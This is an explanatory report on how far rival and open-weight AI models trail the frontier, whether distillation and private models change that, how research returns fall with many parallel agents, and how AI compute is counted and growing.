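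The four-month lag for open-weight models is a low estimate. Epoch AI counted an open model as having caught up when its score was not significantly worse than a closed model's. Requiring a higher score raises the lag to six months. The open models were also 8 points behind on average, which would take about seven months to make up at 14 points a year.

The last two rows come from Epoch AI's research collection *Open-weight models*. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model for cybersecurity in October. Epoch AI built its cybersecurity index from about fifteen tests, most of which measure how well a model can write exploits, programs that take advantage of software flaws. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, had estimated that the previous version, GLM-5.2, lagged by 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for earlier open models.

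The leading American labs are much closer together. In February 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google released models within two weeks of each other. The models scored 155.3, 155.9 and 156.6 in Epoch AI's data. At 14 points a year, that spread equals about five weeks of progress, and it is smaller than the uncertainty in the scores. Meta's Muse Spark scored 155.1 two months later. If one of these labs makes a discovery, the others' products usually seem to match its benefits within a few months, whether or not those labs have made the same discovery.

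### Why the choice of tests matters

The same model can look almost level with the frontier on one set of tests and half a year behind on another.

| Model | Shorter estimate | Longer estimate |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2 months (DeepSeek's own choice of tests) | 8 months (US government tests) |
| Z.ai GLM-5.2 | 3.4 months (Artificial Analysis index) | 6 months (US government tests) |
| Moonshot Kimi K3 | 1.2 to 1.6 months (Artificial Analysis index) | 4.4 to 5.3 months (ECI) |

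The government estimates come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. CAISI (2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro nearly matched OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on mathematics, scoring 97% on one contest to GPT-5.5's 100%. Both scores were at or near the maximum, so the contest may understate the gap. On a private test of rewriting programs in another language, DeepSeek scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. CAISI had committed to its set of tests in advance, so it couldn't pick the ones on which DeepSeek did badly.

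Even without cheating, developers can prepare their models for well-known public tests by training them on similar problems. Private tests make this harder. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which was six months older. On cybersecurity, it matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was only four months older. The shorter estimate for GLM-5.2 comes from yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026), which uses an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

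How close a rival appears also depends on which skills are tested. According to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), 58% of the Artificial Analysis index consists of agent tasks and short programming problems, which Kimi K3 does well on. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly weaker than the latest frontier models on cybersecurity.

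The lag also depends on whether it is measured back from a rival's new model to the earlier models it matches, or forward from a leading model's release to the date rivals match it. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* estimates that Kimi K3, released in July 2026, was as capable as American models from four or five months earlier. It also projects that Chinese models will match Anthropic's Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after its release. The forward lag is longer because Mythos Preview was a large advance. The projection is uncertain, partly because Mythos Preview's ECI score is itself an estimate.

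People also disagree about whether the gap is closing. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, divide the history of language models into three eras: early scaling, reasoning and agents. They found that in each new era, open models took half as long as in the one before to match the era's first closed model. Yet Epoch AI's average lag for open models rose from three months in 2023–2025 to four in early 2026. These findings could both be right if followers are matching the first model of each era faster, but leaders release better models before they do.

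### Whether copying can close a tenfold gap

Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. In April 2026, Epoch AI argued that labs with so much less compute probably can't make up the difference by using what they have more efficiently.

An improvement that helps every lab equally leaves a tenfold gap between labs unchanged, so to catch up, poorer labs need improvements that help them more than they help richer ones. Epoch AI doubts that poorer labs can gain this advantage by inventing or copying methods, because rich labs have excellent researchers and can copy too.

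Distillation is different, because the lab with the weaker model has more to learn. The evidence on how much compute it saves is patchy. Olmo 3, an open model, beat comparable models after training on a sixth as much text, but distillation was only part of the method. GPT-5 mini probably has several times fewer parameters than GPT-5, yet people preferred the larger model's answers only about 56% of the time. The smaller model does worse on some tests, particularly those that require a lot of factual knowledge. Epoch AI guesses from examples like these that distillation narrows the gap without closing it.

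The measured lags are roughly consistent with this. If the leaders' compute grows fourfold a year, a tenfold gap in compute equals about 20 months of growth, but Chinese models have trailed by an average of only seven months. In seven months, the leaders' compute grows 2.2-fold. A follower with a tenth of the leaders' current compute would therefore need to use it about 4.5 times as efficiently as the leaders used theirs seven months earlier. Some of that efficiency gain would come from distillation and some from ordinary improvements in training, which the leaders would have made as well.

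One objection is that small advantages multiply. If a poorer lab gained a factor of 1.5 from its own inventions, 2 from copying and 3 from distillation, it would be nine times as efficient and would nearly close the gap. Epoch AI would reply that richer labs also get most of the first two gains, so only distillation gives the poorer lab much of an advantage.

Another objection is that the tenfold figure doesn't apply to every follower. Alibaba runs a large cloud business and may have much more compute than MiniMax or Z.ai. Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad or smuggle them in. And a major discovery can outweigh a large difference in compute for a while, as R1 showed. Epoch AI accepts that this could happen again, but points out that OpenAI, a rich lab, invented reasoning models.

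A lab that is behind may not want to match the best model, because many customers would accept a model that is months older if it is cheap enough. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less to run than GPT-5.4 mini, a similarly capable American model, on five of seven tests.

The argument doesn't apply to the five labs with the most compute, because a several-fold saving can make up for the gaps between them.

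### Whether unreleased models will lengthen the lead

Rivals can't distill a model that its developer keeps private. Meanwhile, the developer can use it to write code, run experiments and build the next model. Anthropic's employees had access to a version of Mythos Preview from February 24, 2026, and the company released Claude Fable 5, which had a similar score, in June. If the February version was about as capable as Claude Fable 5, Anthropic had it for three and a half months before releasing a comparable model to the public.

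OpenAI has published the most about how much this kind of access helps. Fortune (2026) reported that in mid-August, OpenAI's research staff used 3.1 workdays of agents' effort for every workday of human labor. OpenAI also said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) quotes a post by Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding tool Codex, calling GPT-6 Astra probably the company's biggest competitive advantage before its general release. He said Astra had let the team bring some plans forward by six months.

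Those plans were for products, and an executive has reason to praise the company's model. The figure of 3.1 agent-workdays also doesn't mean that research goes 3.1 times as fast, because agents' work may be less useful than people's, and researchers still have to check it and wait for experiments to finish. The "research intern" goal required a system to handle tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, but, as Liberty notes, people could still give it direction at the start and while it worked.

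Even a modest increase in speed could matter if it lasted. If private models made a leader's research 10% faster than a rival's, its lead would grow by 1.2 months a year. At 50% faster, the lead would grow by six months a year, more than the current gap between the top American labs. Liberty asks whether such a lead would grow faster than the knowledge behind it spreads. If the leader always has its next model before rivals can use its last one, releasing a model won't let them catch up.

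Mink argues in *OpenAI’s research agents show how frontier labs could compound their advantage* that the cost of running agents could add to frontier labs' advantage. According to OpenAI's September report, its median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at list prices. Over 250 working days, that would come to more than $150,000, about as much as a junior researcher at DeepSeek earns in a year. OpenAI pays less than list price for its own models, but a rival that had to buy similar access would not get that saving.

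But rivals have unreleased models of their own, and can often pay to use the leader's previous one. Meta, for example, reportedly spends billions of dollars a year on Claude. A lab one model behind loses only the extra speed the newest model provides, which may be small if the older one already handles most routine work.

The measured lags don't yet show leaders steadily pulling away. Open models' general lag rose slightly between 2025 and early 2026, while UK AISI found a shorter lag in cybersecurity. But these measurements could miss a growing lead. Epoch AI can score only models that outsiders have tested. If a lab kept its best model private for a year, its rivals would seem closer than they were.

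## How returns fall as more research runs at the same time

A lab with a strong private model can run thousands of copies as research agents. How much this speeds up research depends on how much each extra agent adds, just as the benefit of having five labs depends on how much the fifth one adds.

### Where values of λ come from

Economists and forecasters usually assume a value for the parallelization exponent, λ, because they have no good way to measure it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which considers how fast technology might advance once AI does most research, uses 0.75. It also discusses a study of whether ideas are getting harder to find, in which Nicholas Bloom and others assumed a λ of 1.

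| λ | Who used it | Basis | Speed-up from ten times the research input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 to 1 | Jones and Williams | A range to test their model | 1.8 to 10 times |
| 0.4 | Some AI forecasters | About the harshest value they thought plausible | 2.5 times |
| 0.5 | Gan | Assumption | 3.2 times |
| 0.75 | *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* | Assumption | 5.6 times |
| 1 | Bloom and others | Assumption | 10 times |

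History can't easily settle which value is right, because two things happen at once. As research effort grows, researchers get in each other's way, but they also use up the easier ideas. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes both effects with a version of Jones's equation:

growth rate of technology = α × S^λ × A^(–β)

S is the number of researchers, A is the level of technology and α is a constant. β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as technology advances. If technology grows at a steady rate, the two effects must balance:

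λ × growth rate of S = β × growth rate of A

Research effort grew by about 4.3% a year from 1930 to 2015. If technology improved by 1.4% a year over that period, a λ of 1 implies a β of 3.1, while a λ of 0.5 implies a β of 1.5. Both pairs fit the past equally well. But if the number of researchers quadrupled overnight, research would go four times as fast under the first pair and only twice as fast under the second.

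Separating the two effects requires changing the amount of research suddenly, before the state of knowledge changes. Nobody can do this with a whole economy, but it is fairly easy with AI agents.

### Trammell's ceiling on useful research

Another problem with a constant λ is that it sets no limit on how fast research can progress. Even if λ is only 0.25, enough researchers could make a century of progress in ten minutes, which Trammell finds implausible. However many engineers a robot factory hired, they couldn't double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would need several rounds of finding, installing and testing improvements.

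Trammell's model therefore includes "parallelization technology", the tools and methods for dividing research among many workers and combining their results. The amount of useful research depends on whichever is scarcer, research input or parallelization technology. If a lab had a million agents but could coordinate only 100,000, the other 900,000 would add nothing until coordination improved.

One reason for the ceiling is that some experiments have to wait for the results of others. A training run is also a long chain of calculations. More chips let a lab do more runs at once, but shortening a single run takes better technology, such as faster chips. The other reason is that agents have to coordinate by making plans that don't repeat each other's, learning from each other's results and fitting their work together.

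Having to wait for earlier experiments to finish is enough to make returns fall sharply. Suppose a project would take one team 100 days. Teams can divide 80 days of the work perfectly, but the other 20 days are experiments that must be run in order.

| Teams | Time needed | Speed-up | λ at this point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 days | 1.0 times | 0.80 |
| 2 | 60 days | 1.7 times | 0.67 |
| 5 | 36 days | 2.8 times | 0.44 |
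| 100 | 20.8 days | 4.8 times | 0.04 |

The teams in this example never duplicate work, yet λ falls from 0.80 to almost zero. Anyone who measured λ with two teams would greatly overestimate what 100 teams could do. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* credits Trammell with a similar idea, that a growing population of AI researchers might do the easily divided tasks first, so λ would fall gradually.

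The ceiling matters most if AI takes over AI research completely. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that progress could then feed on itself. Better algorithms would let the same chips run more AI researchers, who would find still better algorithms. In Trammell's model, the outcome also depends on how quickly the ceiling rises:

- If the ceiling rises at least as fast as research input, the usual prediction of an explosion still holds.
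- If it rises more slowly than research input but faster than the technological frontier, there is still an explosion, but a slower one.
- If it rises only fast enough for ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate, but progress doesn't keep accelerating.

One objection is that AI researchers would think faster than people as well as outnumber them. Making researchers faster doesn't add anyone to coordinate with, so the limit on parallel work wouldn't apply in the same way. Trammell accepts a version of this objection, since AI systems could also develop better judgment about which experiments to run, but faster thinking wouldn't make the experiments finish sooner.

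Another objection is that copies of an AI model may be very easy to coordinate, since they start with the same knowledge and can share code and records instantly. Trammell expects this to raise the ceiling a lot, but only once. A larger difficulty is that nobody knows how high the ceiling is. Trammell thinks a shortage of research input has usually limited growth more than the ceiling has, so we can learn little about the ceiling from past growth.

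Whether rival labs are wasteful depends partly on what causes the ceiling. If the main cause is the difficulty of coordinating people inside one organization, five labs can use more researchers than one. Extra labs help less if the main cause is that experiments must happen in order, and because labs keep their results secret, each has to work through the whole sequence itself.

### Repetition inside a lab and between labs

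Two teams at the same company can also run the same experiment by accident. A manager can reduce this by giving them different problems or by keeping a record of past experiments that both can search. But managers at Anthropic can't search OpenAI's records, so better coordination tools should reduce duplication within labs much more than between them.

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) gives some idea of how much labs could gain from better organization. It reports March 2024 interviews with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine each employee replaced by 30 AI copies that think 30 times as fast. The company would have 900 times as much mental labor, but its compute for experiments would grow only at the usual rate.

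One researcher worried that extra workers might not lead to extra projects: "Maybe it's just really hard to divide up the work between them". Extra workers might also create work for each other, such as code review. One benefit that came up in the interviews was that the copies could log every experiment, including why they ran it and what they learned.

This table converts the researchers' estimates into speed-ups. The last column covers moving staff and idle chips to better uses, not just avoiding repeated work.

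| Researcher | Overall pace of AI progress | Gain from better use of staff and chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 to 3 times | 1.2 times |
| 2 | 3.3 times | About 1.5 to 2 times |
| 3 | 20 times | 10 to 100 times |
| 4 | 2.5 to 10 times | Little |
| 5 | 3 to 10 times | 1.05 times |

The five researchers disagreed about how badly their companies were organized, and the one who gave the highest figure in the last column called it very uncertain. The interviewers found all five through their own professional networks, and none of the researchers had yet worked with today's research agents.

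The exponent would be 0.44 if 900 times the labor made research 20 times as fast, and 0.10 if it only doubled the pace. These figures are too low to use as λ for a lab's total research, because compute wouldn't grow with the labor in either case. Most of the researchers expected experiments to be the main bottleneck, and one said there was already a backlog of experiments.

### How much the hundredth agent adds

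*Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 100 AI agents on 12 tasks, including speeding up code for chips, writing formal proofs and exploiting a flaw in a web browser. Each agent worked for 12 hours, and a program scored its attempts. Some agents worked alone, and others in teams that shared an online forum.

When agents work alone, adding more helps only by improving the best score. If scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), the expected best score is the average plus some number of standard deviations, which measure how widely the scores vary.

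| Independent agents | Expected best score, in standard deviations above the average | Added by the last agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | – |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.004 |

On a task of classifying items in a network, agents working alone averaged 52.1 points out of 100, with a standard deviation of 11.8. By this calculation, a second agent would raise the expected best score by 6.7 points, a fifth by 1.6 and a hundredth by 0.04.

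Teams of ten averaged 79.0 points on the same task, with a standard deviation of 8.5. The expected best score among ten such teams is therefore 79.0 + 1.54 × 8.5, or about 92. Among 100 agents working alone, the expected best is 52.1 + 2.51 × 11.8, or about 82. The teams' actual advantage on this task was 17%, slightly larger than these estimates imply, and it averaged 27% across all 12 tasks. Their largest gain was in formalizing a difficult piece of mathematics, where the best team scored 54.8 and the best lone agent scored 19.0.

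But putting all 100 agents in one team made them less effective. On each of the four tasks where Wang and colleagues tried it, a team of 100 did worse than a team of 64, and ten teams of ten beat the team of 100 by 8% to 30%. Agents tended to copy good solutions, and in one run six of eight teammates resubmitted another agent's new best solution within ten minutes. Copying helps a small team, but it can lead a large one to settle on a single approach too soon.

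Ten separate teams are a bit like ten rival labs, because members share findings within their team but not with other teams. The experiment is therefore some of the best evidence that separate groups can discover more than a single large group can, even if they sometimes repeat each other's work. It isn't an argument against common ownership, though, because a jointly owned project could also keep its teams separate.

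The result for the largest teams is also uncertain. Wang and colleagues ran only one to five teams of each size above ten. In teams of 64 and 100, the forum's index listed only new and unread posts, so better software might have prevented some of the decline.

### When agents share nothing

In *AIRA2*, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when agents can't see each other's work at all. The agents, each using its own chip, entered 30 past machine-learning competitions. In most of the tests, they could build on a shared collection of solutions. The table gives the agents' average percentile rank among the competitions' entrants.

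| Arrangement | After 3 hours | After 24 hours | After 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 41.3 | 56.8 | 63.5 |
| Four agents, sharing | 56.9 | 71.2 | 76.5 |
| Eight agents, sharing | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| Eight agents, not sharing | 54.7 | 64.0 | 65.2 |

Eight sharing agents did at least as well in 3 hours as one agent did in 24, using the same total chip time. Over that range, working in parallel wasted nothing, as if λ were 1. But after 24 hours, eight agents were only 0.6 points ahead of four, much less than the margin of error, so no single value of λ describes both results.

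Hambardzumyan and colleagues also fitted a formula to the scores, with N agents working for t hours:

rank = 100 × g ÷ (g + 1), where g = 0.973 × log₁₀(2.631t + 1) × log₁₀(4.854N + 1)

For a 24-hour run, the formula gives a rank of 57 for one agent, 74 for eight and 83 for 100. Seven extra agents would add about 16 points, and the next 92 would add only 9. The figure for 100 agents is a guess far outside the tested range, and the formula can't show the decline that Wang and colleagues found in large teams.

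Eight agents that didn't share their work finished only slightly ahead of a single agent. Hambardzumyan and colleagues say this setup effectively "wastes" seven of the eight chips, although it reaches the same level sooner. Secrecy between real labs probably does less harm, because the agents in this experiment that didn't share also forgot their own work after each submission, whereas a lab can build on everything it has learned.

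### Agents that fail to share what they know

Letting agents talk doesn't guarantee they will share the right information. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two people to hire. The facts all four knew favored the wrong option, while facts that only individual agents knew showed which was right. The agents discussed the choice and then voted.

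Groups using most of Anthropic's models chose correctly in 17% to 36% of runs, while groups of Mythos 5, the best model in the test, did so in about 85%. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time, so the decisions themselves weren't hard. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* found a similar gap across 15 models and 65 tasks, with groups right 30.1% of the time and single agents with complete information right 80.7% of the time.

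A merger of AI labs could have the same problem. One team might know that a training method fails on large models, but that knowledge saves no compute if nobody mentions it when another team proposes the method. Mythos 5's score suggests that more capable models may be much better at sharing what they know.

Sharing matters less when the work divides naturally. Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and had them look for security flaws in 15 open-source programs. They found 266, while agents working separately found 21 using about a quarter as much text. But around half of the 266 were in parts of the programs where the separate agents hadn't been told to look. In the parts that both groups searched, the two groups were about equally efficient. The agents with the forum also found 12 of the 21 flaws that the separate agents found.

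Work that doesn't divide neatly is harder to do in parallel. When Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents build a computer game, older models made many conflicting changes and then abandoned them, especially in larger groups. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview had fewer conflicts, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference.

Managers can even make a team perform worse. Wang and colleagues tested teams in which one agent assigned all the work and the others could communicate only through it. On a task to locate the source of groundwater pollution, the workers repeatedly had to wait for the manager, and the best of ten managed teams scored 68.4, below the unmanaged teams' average of 76.5.

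Specialized roles seem to help when agents can also share their findings. In *AReaL-RSI* (2026), agents that had roles and shared findings produced chip code that took 1.3% to 33.9% less time to run than code from agents that shared findings but had no roles, and 1.9% to 27.5% less than code from agents working independently.

### Mixing models from different companies

Copies of one model tend to have the same ideas. In an early version of Anthropic's game experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their separate versions of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop". Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. A group that combined Claude, GPT and Gemini might therefore duplicate fewer ideas than a group of Claudes.

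So far, little evidence suggests that mixing models helps. Wenzhe Li and colleagues found in *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (2025) that combining several answers from the best single model usually beat combining answers from different models. Mixing added variety but lowered the average quality. Azhar and Warren (2026) report in *Why one AI is better than four* that when they blended several models' answers, the result kept only about a quarter of the good ideas that came from just one model.

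But those tests merged answers into one, which can easily lose unusual ideas. Separate labs would each pursue their own. Oyama and colleagues note that most research on teams of AI scientists assumes that one organization controls every agent. In *The Collaboration Gap* (2026), Davidson, Fourney and colleagues also found few studies of how agents cooperate without a fixed system for communicating. Nobody seems to have compared a mixed group with copies of one model on a long research project.

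### The test Trammell proposed

Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents the same research problem for the same length of time. Researchers could see at what group size agents start to duplicate work or get in each other's way, and whether better coordination tools let groups grow larger before this happens. Keeping the time fixed would help separate these losses from the effect of ideas getting harder to find.

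The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard as fast as possible on eight H100 chips, is one possible problem to study. It resembles part of the work that frontier labs do, and METR (2026), which measures AI systems' abilities, notes that it has a long public record of improvements. Trammell also suggests studying that record. Many teams could have found the improvements at once if they work independently of each other, but extra teams would have had to wait if each improvement depends on earlier ones.

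The experiment by Wang and colleagues comes closest to Trammell's test. It ran up to 100 agents for a fixed time, though on different problems. Smaller experiments on training language models give mixed results. In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026), four agents working in parallel did no better than one at improving a small language model, but did 21% better on a programming contest problem.

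Adding chips has worked better than adding agents. SkyPilot, which makes software for running jobs on many machines, gave one agent 16 chips and estimated that the agent reached its best result nine times as fast as it would have running one experiment at a time. That implies an exponent of 0.79, but the one-at-a-time figure was simulated. In *AutoScientists* (2026), four chips completed experiments 2.18 times as fast as one, which implies 0.56. Neither figure reflects duplication between teams, because the number of agents stayed the same.

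Other projects were larger but didn't vary the size of the team. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), two AI systems did about 10,000 training runs over two weeks in a version of the contest scored by the number of training steps. They lowered the record by 2%, from 2,990 steps to 2,930.

*CompoundingKernel* (2026) describes more than a thousand agent sessions working at once to speed up code for chips. Early on, agents were waiting in line for every chip, yet the chips were busy only about 13% of the time, because each agent reserved one while still preparing its code. Adding more agents at that point would probably only have made the line longer. After the developers fixed the reservation problem and made several other changes, the system tested 3.6 times as many candidates per hour on the same chips.

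## Largest training run, leading lab or whole industry: which compute to count

Forecasts of AI progress often start from how much compute will be available. Available compute could mean the compute in the largest single training run, the leading lab's research compute, the research compute of all the frontier labs, or the world's stock of AI chips. These quantities are very different. By the end of 2025, the world's stock was over 200 times as large as the part OpenAI was probably using for final training runs.

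### What each quantity can predict

| Quantity | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|
| Largest training run | How capable can the best single model be? |
| Leading lab's research compute | How quickly can one lab improve its methods? |
| All frontier labs' research compute | How quickly can the industry make discoveries? |
| World's stock of AI chips | How much AI can the world run, and how many chips could a lab or government still acquire? |

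Two equal training runs aren't equivalent to one run with twice the compute, because training adjusts a single set of parameters in many small steps, each starting from the result of the last. If OpenAI and Google DeepMind each trained a model with 10²⁷ operations, customers could choose between two models, but neither would have been trained with 2 × 10²⁷ operations. Epoch AI notes that a lab with a million H100-equivalents could do dozens of runs on the scale of GPT-4 at the same time. Those runs would produce dozens of models like GPT-4 rather than a much better one.

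Findings from different labs' experiments, by contrast, can be combined. If OpenAI found a better way to choose training data and DeepMind found a better way to reward correct answers, a lab that knew both could use them in the same model. It therefore makes sense to add up the labs' research compute when asking about discoveries, if the labs discover different things and the findings spread.

Many of the world's AI chips are not used for frontier models. Some are used to recommend videos or choose advertisements, and others to generate images, control robots or run smaller companies' models.

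### From 20 million chips to one training run

Epoch AI estimates that chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. New chips take time to install, so fewer were running: about 16 million if installation takes three months, or about 12 million if it takes six. The table uses 16 million.

| At the end of 2025 | H100-equivalents | Share of chips sold |
|---|---|---|
| All AI chips sold | 20,000,000 | 100% |
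| AI chips in operation | 16,000,000 | 80% |
| Five largest labs, all uses | 6,130,000 | 31% |
| Five largest labs, research | 3,060,000 | 15% |
| OpenAI, all uses | 1,740,000 | 9% |
| OpenAI, research | 870,000 | 4% |
| OpenAI, final training runs | 84,000 | 0.4% |

The research rows assume that every lab used half its compute for research, as OpenAI did in 2025. The last row assumes that final training runs took 9.6% of research compute, as they did at OpenAI in 2024. That figure is an average over the year, and a lab can use many more chips than the average during the few months a run lasts.

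The assumed research share of one half is too low for Anthropic. Its reported 2025 spending implies that about 60% of its compute went to research, or roughly 720,000 H100-equivalents. That is 17% less than OpenAI's research compute, although Anthropic's total compute was 32% less. Nobody outside Google, Meta and SpaceX knows how their labs divide compute between research and other uses.

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had 10% to 15% of the world's operating AI compute and that the five labs together probably had under half. Its more detailed estimates from September fit this fairly well. The medians for the five labs add up to 38% of the total if 16 million chips are operating, or 51% if slow installation has kept that number to 12 million.

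The world total is a rough estimate. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives ranges for particular chips, most of which span a factor of about two. It covers only five chip designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei) and doesn't subtract retired chips. Retirements probably matter little, because most of the stock is new.

### How fast each quantity has grown

| Quantity | Growth per year | Period |
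|---|---|---|
| Largest training runs | 5-fold | Since 2020 |
| Largest data center | 3.3-fold | Since August 2024 |
| OpenAI's total compute | 4.5-fold | 2025 |
| OpenAI's research compute | About 3-fold | 2025 |
| World's stock of AI chips | About 3-fold | 2025 |
| World's stock of AI chips | 2.6-fold | Year to late 2026 |

The figure for training runs comes from Epoch AI, which gives a 90% range of four- to sixfold a year for frontier language models. The largest run it knew of was Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Labs may well have done larger runs since, but they disclose little about them. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that training compute for the most notable AI models of all kinds had grown more slowly, at 4.1-fold a year since 2010, and attributed this growth mainly to larger clusters of chips.

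OpenAI's total compute is usually said to have grown about fourfold in 2025. Epoch AI's median estimates based on electrical capacity rose 4.5-fold, from 386,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 to 1.74 million a year later. Its estimates based on OpenAI's cloud bills rose only 3.2-fold, from 506,000 to 1.64 million. Epoch AI prefers the capacity method because OpenAI disclosed its capacity directly, while the bills cover a whole year and are less informative about its last day.

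OpenAI's research compute grew more slowly than its total compute because a larger share went to serving customers. Research accounted for about 74% of its compute spending in 2024 and about half in 2025. Applying those shares to the year-end totals gives 284,000 and 870,000 H100-equivalents, a threefold increase. Using total compute to estimate research compute would have overstated that growth by almost half.

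Less is known about the five labs' combined compute. Anthropic's compute grew from about 209,000 H100-equivalents to 1.19 million in 2025, and its combined total with OpenAI grew 4.9-fold. In May, Epoch AI said it knew too little about DeepMind and Meta to measure their growth.

Growth in the world's stock of computing power seems to be slowing. In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that it had grown an average of 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, published in November, gives 2.6-fold. The slowdown is probably mainly because sales of new chips are growing more slowly than at the start of the boom. According to Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 but has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

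The stock's growth rate gradually approaches that of sales. If the stock tripled to 20 million in 2025, chip makers added about 13 million that year. If they add 2.5 times as many in 2026, the stock will grow 2.7-fold to 53 million. If sales grow 2.5-fold again in 2027, the stock will grow 2.6-fold.

Sales could be slowing further, but Epoch AI found that the evidence was not statistically significant and might only reflect a lull before Nvidia's new Rubin chips. Shipments of Google's TPUs have not slowed. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom, which supplies them, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, twice as many as in the second quarter and more than OpenAI's whole fleet at the end of 2025.

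H100-equivalents also miss some improvements in chips. The 4.6-fold growth in Li's title refers to the world's capacity to run AI agents, which grew nearly twice as fast as the standard measure of compute. If agents do a growing share of the labs' research, the standard measure will understate how much more research the same labs can attempt.

### Dividing the growth of the largest run into three parts

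The size of the largest run depends on how much compute the world has, how much of it the leading lab uses, and how much of the lab's compute goes into the run. If runs last as long as before and use chips as efficiently,

growth of largest run = growth of world compute × growth of lab's share × growth of run's share of the lab

Suppose the world's compute triples in a year while the lab's quadruples. The lab's share of the world's compute then grows by a factor of 4 ÷ 3, or about 1.33. If the training run uses the same share of the lab's compute as before, the run's compute also quadruples.

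| Case | World compute | Lab's share | Run's share of the lab | Largest run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run keeps its share of the lab | × 3 | × 1.33 | × 1 | × 4 |
| Lab moves a quarter of the run's share to experiments | × 3 | × 1.33 | × 0.75 | × 3 |
| Lab's share of the world stops rising | × 3 | × 1 | × 1 | × 3 |
| Both changes | × 3 | × 1 | × 0.75 | × 2.25 |

Labs can quickly change how they divide their compute, so the size of a lab's largest training run is hard to predict even if you know exactly how many chips the lab has. GPT-5's final training run probably used less compute than GPT-4.5's, even though OpenAI was rapidly adding chips at the time.

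Data center size may be another limit. According to Epoch AI, the capacity of the world's biggest AI data center has doubled about every seven months since August 2024, or 3.3-fold growth a year. A lab whose fleet grows fourfold a year would therefore have to spread its chips over more sites, and training one model across several sites is harder than training it at one.

### What happens when a lab's share stops rising

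A lab's compute can grow faster than the world's total only while others still have chips for it to take over. Epoch AI illustrates this with two leading labs that together use 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple their compute every year while the world's total triples. In this table, the world starts with 100 units of compute.

| Year | World's compute | Two labs' compute | Two labs' share |
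|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| 1 | 300 | 80 | 27% |
| 2 | 900 | 320 | 36% |
| 3 | 2,700 | 1,280 | 47% |
| 4 | 8,100 | 5,120 | 63% |
| 5 | 24,300 | 20,480 | 84% |
| 6 | 72,900 | 81,920 | 112% |

The labs couldn't sustain this growth in the sixth year, because they would need more chips than exist. Even if they took every chip in the world that year, their compute would grow only 3.6-fold. After that, it could grow no faster than the world's total. In practice, growth would slow earlier, since advertisers, scientists and other AI companies would still want some chips.

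If the world's compute grew 2.6-fold a year instead of threefold, the two labs would reach 100% of it in 3.7 years instead of 5.6.

It is less clear how fast the labs' shares are rising now. Josh You found that spending on compute has been growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Anthropic's rose from $433 million in 2023 to an annual rate of almost $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026. How much AI computing power this spending buys depends on prices. Historically, a dollar has bought about 30% more each year. At that rate, the two labs' combined compute would grow about 4.4-fold a year, and their share of the world's would rise from 18% at the end of 2025 to over half by the end of 2027.

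But Epoch AI also reported in May that the price of renting chips had risen about 30% in 2026. If the labs had paid 30% more for all their compute, it would have grown only 2.6-fold, the same as the world's, and their share would not have risen. The actual growth was probably between the two estimates, because OpenAI reportedly rents most of its chips on long contracts, which protect it from sudden price increases.

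Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, expects the share of the world's usable AI compute controlled by Anthropic and OpenAI to rise quickly and exceed half by 2028, according to Wallstreetcn's *By 2028, most of the world's AI compute will belong to just two companies*. He expects the industry to add 30, 50 and then 70 gigawatts of capacity in successive years, with the two labs taking half the new capacity by the end of 2027. The newest chips do three to five times as much work per watt as the previous generation, so a lab that gets half of them could have far more than half of the useful compute.

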